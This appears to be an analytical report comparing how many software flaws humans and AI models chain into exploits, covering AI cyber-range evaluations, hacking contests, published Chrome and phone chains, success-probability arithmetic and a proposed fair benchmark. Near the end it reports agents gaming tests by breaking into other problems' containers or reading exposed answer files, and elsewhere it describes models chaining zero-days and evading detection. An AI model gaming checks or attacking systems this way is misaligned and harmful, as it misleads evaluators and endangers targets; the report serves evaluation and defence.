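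GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found the WordPress chain in July, failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

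According to AISI, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools. This is closer to building a chain than anything in The Last Ones, because the models had to discover for themselves which weaknesses could be used together.

It still doesn't give a chain depth. Because no route was planted, AISI had no list of flaws to check off. To find the depth, somebody would have to reconstruct each successful attack from its log and decide which links it needed. Different runs might also have used different flaws.

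The first link would be hard to classify. AISI misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. This misconfiguration is a flaw by the definition used here, but AISI treats it as an error in the starting position and plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network. An attack that used the router and two other flaws would have a depth of three if the misconfiguration counts as a flaw and two if it doesn't.

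Zero Energy also lacked some defences that a real company might have. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alerts, and the software didn't have the latest security updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

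Another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra supports that caution. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model succeeded every time on a set of single network-attack tasks but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two organisations must be using the word for different levels of defence. In Irregular's tests of whether models could avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. That weakness doesn't hinder a model in The Last Ones, where no one is trying to detect the attack.

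### Contests between people and AI systems

Human results are available for many contests but not for the ranges. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into prepared targets to recover hidden strings of text, and the team with the most points wins.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, held a contest for AI and human teams in April 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy tasks, about as well as the 403 human teams did. The human teams did far better on the final tasks, which needed several steps.

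AI systems also did well in contests with many competitors. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two tournaments run by Palisade Research in which AI agents beat most human competitors. One of these may be the Hack The Box contest, so it may not be separate evidence. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) entered their own AI system in a 48-hour contest on industrial equipment with more than 1,000 teams, and it briefly held first place. A temporary lead partly reflects speed, because a system that solves the easy tasks quickly can lead until human teams finish the hard ones.

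The AI results from 2026 are stronger, but people still won some of the contests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers an in-person contest with 95 participants. Four autonomous agents attempted the same tasks, beat most of the human teams and came second overall. The tasks were new, so the agents couldn't have learned the solutions in training.

*24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that an AI team worked unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of the 44 tasks and came 20th out of 362 teams. The team's developer, claw-stack, reported these results itself.

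In the most recent large comparison, Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the top human team solved more challenges than the top AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. But 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, so most of the strongest competitors were people working with AI. Hack The Box concludes that human skill is becoming more important. That may be right, but the company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells training to people.

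In NeuroGrid, an earlier Hack The Box contest, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 teams with AI agents had 72 hours for 36 tasks. ThreatCluster's *AI-Augmented Teams Outperform Humans in Cybersecurity Competition* reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams struggled. If better players are more likely to bring an agent, comparing the two groups' scores would exaggerate how much the agents helped.

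Purely human teams are also becoming harder to find for comparison. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, written by the organisers of a contest, describes logs from 2026 that show automated scanning and wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them. Some entrants were disqualified. Others presumably used AI more discreetly, so an AI system that beats "human" teams may be beating some that also used AI.

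*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2026) compared the two groups on a real network instead of a set of puzzles. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, but an agent called ARTEMIS produced work comparable to that of the strongest. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals. A tester in such an exercise can do well by reporting many unrelated flaws, so a high score doesn't require a chain.

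### What the difficulty labels mean

The published labels on these tasks describe their difficulty, not the number of flaws needed to solve them. AISI, for instance, sorts its capture-the-flag tasks by the cybersecurity experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks require one to three years, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks in April. A year earlier, no model had solved any expert task. In May, AISI reported that the newer version succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. These are among the hardest tasks a model has solved alone in any published test, but AISI doesn't say how many flaws they contain. The number can't be inferred from the difficulty, because a task that takes ten years' experience might depend on one subtle cryptographic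 mistake, while a beginner's task could have three obvious flaws in a row.

Hack The Box's distinction between one-step and multi-step tasks comes closest to a label for chain depth. In 2025, AI teams kept up with people on one-step tasks but fell clearly behind on multi-step ones. Results from The Last Ones suggest that the strongest models have since overcome much of that weakness. But the final tasks in 2025 may have been difficult because they needed several flaws, or because they needed a lot of searching and careful use of what the players found, and counting steps doesn't show which.

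## Why human and machine chain lengths cannot yet be compared

The longest exploit chain published by people combines 11 or more flaws, compared with four or perhaps five for AI models. Nobody has given both the same targets and the same budget, so this difference doesn't show that people are better at chaining. The table lists the main cases with a count of flaws. It leaves out ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks, because their scores don't record how many flaws an attack used. A dash marks an unknown value.

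| Case | Flaws | Who found and joined them | Defences | Time or cost | Who checked the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov, Chrome, 2012 | 8 to 14 | One person | On | – | Google, which ran the contest |
| MWR Labs, Galaxy S8, 2017 | 11 | A team of people | On | – | Contest organisers |
| Operation Triangulation, iPhones, 2023 | 4 or 5 | Unknown attackers | On | – | Kaspersky, which recovered it |
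| Gannon, Galaxy S24, 2024 | 5 | A person | On | – | Contest organisers |
| Calif, Chrome, 2026 | 5 | Three people with AI tools | On, but the chain stops at the graphics process | Three months, part-time | Calif; Google paid rewards |
| Mythos Preview, unnamed browser, 2026 | 4 | Model | On | – | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, Linux, 2026 | 2 to 4 | Model | On, starting from a user account | – | Anthropic |
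| Unreleased Claude model, Chrome, 2026 | 4 | Model, with some human guidance | On | – | Anthropic; Google credited some of the flaws |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face, 2026 | At least 3 | Models | Live systems | Days | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| ChainAgent, Paymenter, 2026 | 3 | Model with a search system | Running application | – | ChainAgent's developers |
| GPT-6 Astra, a browser and an operating system, 2026 | At least 2 each | Model, in tests led by experts | On | – | OpenAI |
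| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, WordPress, 2026 | 2 | Model | Standard site | 10 hours, about $25 | Two outside companies |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Discord's engine, 2026 | 2 | Researcher chose them, model joined them | No outer sandbox | $2,283 and 20 hours of a person's time | Hacktron |

Almost every pair of rows differs in several ways. The longest human chains consist of logic flaws, while most of the AI chains against browsers and operating systems rely on memory corruption. The human chains also have better outside confirmation, but nobody knows what most of them cost.

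Practitioners have suggested four explanations for the chain lengths. Human memory and time might limit them, or the target's barriers might determine them. Machines might work faster and search more widely without building longer chains, or they might be able to build longer chains when a target requires them.

### Do memory and time limit people?

Someone building a long chain has to keep track of what each flaw provides, what state it leaves the program in and what the next flaw needs. In a March 2026 article for PentesterLab, Nyffenegger writes that finding a zero-day has always taken expertise, luck and resilience, and that AI agents make luck and resilience much less important because the agents don't get bored. If he is right, people probably abandon many long chains partway and publish the ones short enough to finish.

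Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* gives this view some support. It describes how three people, working part-time with Gemini, Claude and Codex, combined five flaws in Chrome. Three of the flaws gave them control of the renderer, and the other two gave them control of the graphics process. The team considers AI clearly better than people at holding many things in working memory. At one point they could read the graphics process's memory only as the positions of pixels, and didn't know how to turn those back into exact bytes. Claude pointed them to a theorem about subtracting floating-point numbers that solved the problem.

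But the same team thinks people are still better at long chains of reasoning across several layers of software, which a deep exploit chain seems to require. When they left Claude to move part of the attack from a test program to the real browser on its own, it tried many strategies but missed the one that worked until it was given a four-word hint.

People have built chains of eight and 11 flaws, so there is no fixed human limit of about five. They can also take notes and divide the work. Time is a more plausible limit. Calif estimates that a top security firm would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time work for a chain like this one, or roughly five to ten weeks per flaw. At that rate, a chain of ten flaws would take one to two years, and Chrome's developers might fix the first flaw before the team finished with the last.

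That is a limit on what is worth attempting, and it depends on the people involved. Alisa Esage, an independent researcher, spent several weeks on Chrome early in 2026 and reports finding flaws in the renderer, the network service and the browser process (Esage, 2026). One person was evidently able to understand all three layers, though finding flaws in each isn't the same as joining them into a chain.

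### Do the target's barriers set the length?

Calif's researchers have also attacked Ladybird, a new browser still in development. *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude found a flaw and wrote a working exploit by itself within hours. The researchers say a specialist team would need months to take over a renderer in Chrome and would still be inside the sandbox. They attribute the difference to eighteen years of security engineering, in which Chrome's developers added each layer because attackers had got past the previous ones.

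SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) similarly argues that AI may give attackers more ways into a company network, but that the network's structure still determines what they can reach from there. TrustedSec adds that a model can't reason its way past a working control. For example, prompting a model can't create a route between two machines that the network doesn't connect.

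The target and its settings determine the minimum number of flaws an attack needs. The Discord case is the strongest evidence for this, because the same attack would have needed a third flaw if the app's maker had turned on the sandbox.

Attackers can use different numbers of flaws against the same target. One team took over a Samsung phone with two flaws, and another took over the same phone with 11. Attacks on Chrome in 2026 provide a looser comparison, because the teams attacked different versions on different operating systems. Calif's chain was the longest, with five flaws, but it got the least far, reaching only the graphics process. Anthropic escaped the sandbox with four flaws, and XBOW's AI agents did so with three.

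People and machines may also need different numbers of flaws to get past the same barrier. Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, and expect the second kind to become much weaker against models. A model might keep trying against a tedious defence where a person would look for another flaw to get round it, and this can make the model's chain shorter. Some models in ExploitGym kept trying in this way when they guessed part of a memory address.

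### Are machines faster and broader, but no deeper?

The published results best fit the view that AI makes exploit chains easier to build. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, isn't persuaded that Mythos Preview finds new kinds of flaw. ISACA thinks the model reduces the time and effort needed to find and chain existing flaws. TrustedSec took a similar view of the WordPress chain. Anthropic expects writing exploits to require much less expertise, which would let more people build chains without making the chains longer.

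The researcher who found the five flaws in Calif's chain had almost no background in browsers, and the team finished in three months of part-time work. But people had already combined five flaws in one exploit many years earlier, and no AI chain in the table combines more flaws than Pinkie Pie's 2012 chain, which used six.

One objection is that joining flaws seems to be a separate skill from finding them, and models are improving at it. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness it had used for Mythos Preview. According to a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, those models found many of the same flaws and described them well, but stopped without completing the chain. Wang and colleagues ran three models in ChainAgent. All three found similar numbers of components, but one drew about twice as many correct links as another. If models keep getting better at joining flaws, they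 could build longer chains.

Anthropic's record is ambiguous. Its longest confirmed chains used four flaws in both April and October, but it probably chose the October example because Chrome is an important target, not to show the longest chain its model could build.

Faster work can also produce longer chains, if time is what limits the length of human ones. If people stop at five flaws because ten would take two years, a team that works three times as fast can build the ten-flaw chain in eight months.

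### Could machines already go deeper?

A July newsletter from PentesterLab (2026) raises the possibility that AI will make web exploit chains more complex. Its reasoning is that people used to abandon many weak primitives because exploiting them took too much effort, and AI reduces that effort. In the newsletter's example, an AI system found two memory-corruption flaws in a component of GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, but turning them into an attack on GitLab took substantial human work.

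Dos Santos is much more confident. He argues that autonomous chaining already exists and points to commercial products that attack internal networks from start to finish. But success on an internal network doesn't show how many flaws a browser exploit could combine.

A Hacktron researcher watched GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra build a renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome with only a few nudges, and concluded that exploit development as people know it is dead for anybody who can afford enough computing power. A renderer exploit is one stage of a full attack on Chrome, so the result is better evidence about how hard each link is to build than about the number of links.

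A commenter on a post by Calif wrote that the idea of AI consistently producing full iPhone and Chrome chains without human help "feels more like snake oil". Someone replied that a lack of evidence for this ability should not be taken as proof that it doesn't exist.

GPT-6 Astra's results answer part of that objection. OpenAI reports that the model built a browser chain that escaped the sandbox and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that experts led this testing. Neither result comes with a success rate, so it is still unclear whether the model can build such chains consistently. In an outside test by Irregular, the model also produced a browser exploit, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off.

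A model's failure in a test doesn't establish its limit either. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Yet in July, according to Epoch AI, Sol and a more capable unreleased model chained at least three zero-days across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The second model and the different targets may explain the contrast, but a reader who took the safety report's finding as a limit would not have expected the July attack.

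None of the published cases shows a model combining eight or ten flaws, and none of the tests discussed so far verifiably required that many, though it's quite possible that current models could do it. Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits they could describe were the simplest ones and didn't show the model's limits, but outsiders can't use undisclosed chains as evidence of how many flaws it can combine.

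### How the odds change with each link

If the links in a chain succeed independently, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the links' chances. With four links that each work 90% of the time, it is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With ten such links, it is 35%. Less reliable links make the odds far worse, but having alternatives for a link helps a lot. With five independent candidates for a link, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

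| Links | 90% per link | 30% per link | 30% each, with five alternatives per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 69% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.0006% | 16% |

The 90% is best read as how reliably a finished link works each time somebody runs the exploit, and the 30% as how likely an attacker is to find a usable flaw for that link. An attacker who fails to find a flaw can search again, often for months, but a victim may open the malicious page only once, and a crash can end the attack.

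A chain can also become more reliable after it is found. Calif had a complete chain in early May, but it failed too often. The team spent a couple more weeks on it, with Claude and Codex making most of the adjustments, until it worked nearly every time. Someone who had measured the chain in early May might have concluded that five links were too many to be practical. A chain of five links that are each 90% reliable would work only 59% of the time, so each of Calif's links must have ended up close to 100%.

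The alternatives in the last column mostly help with finding a working chain. They make a finished exploit more reliable only if it can detect a failure and switch to another flaw without causing a crash.

### Why the links aren't independent

The five alternatives might all fail for the same reason. Chrome's MiraclePtr defence, which Esage had to deal with while writing her exploits, makes it much harder to exploit many flaws that come from using memory after the program has released it. If all five alternatives are flaws of that kind and MiraclePtr stops them, having five is no better than having one, and the chance of a four-link chain falls from 48% back to 0.8%.

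One link can also damage another, because a later link may disturb the memory layout that an earlier one relies on. Two links that each work 90% of the time when tested alone may therefore work much less often together. To prevent such damage, Calif's AI tools set aside a "critical zone" in the exploit where nothing was allowed to change.

Dependence between links can also help the attacker. A program with one badly written component probably has others, and a technique that works on one link may be useful on the next. If 30% of targets were weak at all four links and the rest were strong at all four, an attacker would succeed at any given link 30% of the time and complete the whole chain 30% of the time. If the links were independent, the same 30% success rate per link would complete the chain only 0.8% of the time. We therefore can't predict the success rate for chains from the success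 rate for single flaws.

### More flaws without longer chains

The 21 renderer flaws and 13 sandbox escapes that Anthropic reported in Chrome can be paired in 273 ways. If only one pair in ten were compatible, there would still be about 27 chains, each two flaws long.

The larger supply of flaws makes a short chain easier to complete. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of being usable in a real attack, the flaws are independent, and any usable renderer flaw works with any usable escape. An attacker with one renderer flaw and one escape would have a 1% chance of having both parts. With 21 renderer flaws and 13 escapes, the chance of having both parts of the same two-flaw chain would be about 66%.

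AI has also found other flaws that could each serve as one link in a chain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists several sandbox escapes, and Google's AI system found a 13-year-old one in Chrome, but an attacker would need a separate renderer flaw to use any of them.

The supply of flaws also shrinks as defenders use the same tools. SecurityWeek reports that Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Nyffenegger argues that this favours defenders, who need to fix only one flaw to break a chain. Fixing many flaws might eventually make the remaining chains longer, if it removes powerful flaws that let attackers complete two steps at once. Longer chains would then be evidence of better defences rather than of more capable attackers.

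### Which chains get published

Published chains are nearly all successes, so they don't show how much effort they took. For example, the run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD crash in April cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues had started about a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in total, and couldn't have known in advance which one would succeed. Those runs also found several dozen other flaws, so the cost of finding the crash lies somewhere between the two figures.

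Results also vary between identical runs. Google scans Chrome's code several times for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). A single success could therefore come from a model that succeeds every time or one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Researchers rarely report failed attempts, though Hacktron reported 27 failed approaches from the Discord work.

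The length of the longest chain is especially sensitive to the number of attempts. Suppose a person and a model are equally skilled, and at every stage of an attempt each has a 50% chance of adding another link; otherwise the attempt ends. If the person makes ten attempts and the model makes 1,000, the person's best chain will typically have three links and the model's will have ten. A list of records would make the model look more than three times as good, even though the two are equally skilled. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the number of attempts adds about one link to the record.

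People and models also both stop adding flaws once they reach the goal. MWR Labs had no reason to add a twelfth flaw once its app was running on the phone, and ChainAgent selects the shorter of two equivalent routes. The length of such a chain is therefore only a lower limit on how many flaws an attacker can combine, and the true limit could be much higher.

Budgets differ at least as much. The times in the table range from ten hours to three months, and nobody outside Operation Triangulation knows whether its builders spent weeks or years. Budgets for human chains rarely include the years the builders spent learning, and budgets for AI chains leave out the expense of training the model.

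AI companies withhold chains until software makers have fixed the flaws. Nyffenegger notes that the teams who sell exploits also work in extreme secrecy, often on computers without internet access, and can't send their work to a hosted model. The public record may therefore lack the best human chains and any attempts by these teams to build longer ones with the strongest AI.

### What a fair test would need

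A fair test would give experts and models the same purpose-built targets, with minimum chain lengths ranging from one flaw to about twelve. That range would extend slightly past the Samsung chain, the best-documented human result. Memory-corruption flaws and logic flaws should have separate sets of targets, because human chains of these two kinds have been so different. The flaws should be new, so that no model has seen them in training.

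The hard part is making sure that a target labelled "eight" needs all eight flaws. The organisers could make eight versions of the target, each with one flaw repaired, and have a separate team attack every version. If anybody still reached the goal, the repaired flaw would be unnecessary and the label would be wrong. A set of twelve targets would need 78 repaired versions. An attack graph could help the organisers look for shorter routes beforehand, but it can include only the flaws they know about.

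The organisers would have to look for shortcuts again after the test. PentesterLab's July newsletter describes agents at the security company ProjectDiscovery that solved test problems by getting into the containers of other problems or finding the answers in exposed files. A program that checks only whether the agent reached the goal would count this as a success at the problem's labelled depth. The organisers should therefore read the record of each success and count the distinct flaws the agent used. The EthiBench benchmark already matches an agent's findings one to one with a list of 108 known flaws, so no agent gets credit for the same flaw twice.

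The flaws at each depth should also be about equally difficult, or a twelve-flaw target might be hard because it contains one very hard flaw. The organisers could measure each flaw's difficulty by starting some participants immediately before it. Suppose these participants exploit each flaw 80% of the time. If success on one flaw didn't affect the chance of success on the next, participants should complete four-flaw chains 41% of the time. If they completed only 20%, the difference would indicate how hard it is to find the flaws and fit them together. Every target should also contain a similar number of real flaws that lead nowhere, so that the planted route isn't obvious.

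A contest can give experts and models equal money or equal time. An expert who works for 40 hours at $60 an hour costs $2,400, and the same sum could buy computing for a model. But many copies of a model can run at once, so they might use up that money in an afternoon. The organisers should report results for both equal money and equal time, because the two could favour different sides. They should also include a group of experts who use AI. Calif's researchers believe that neither they nor the models could have built their chain alone, and a contest between people and machines would not test that combination.

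A fair comparison needs repeated runs. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Running a model more times is cheap, but human trials are expensive. Ten experts each spending 40 hours on a target at every depth would work 4,800 hours, which would cost $288,000 at $60 an hour, and the best exploit writers would charge much more. That is still a modest sum for an AI company, and the results would be better evidence than another impressive example.

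The results should give the share of all attempts that succeeded at each depth and, separately, how often each finished exploit works when rerun. Reporting only the record depth would again favour whoever made the most attempts.

Such results could distinguish between the four explanations. If memory limits people, the experts' success rate should drop sharply beyond some depth even when they get more time. If only time limits them, extra hours should move that drop to a greater depth. If the target's barriers set the length of published chains, both groups should go well past their usual four or five flaws once a target requires it. If machines are only faster, they should finish the short chains sooner but fail at about the same depth as the experts. If machines can go deeper, they should still succeed on targets where the experts fail.
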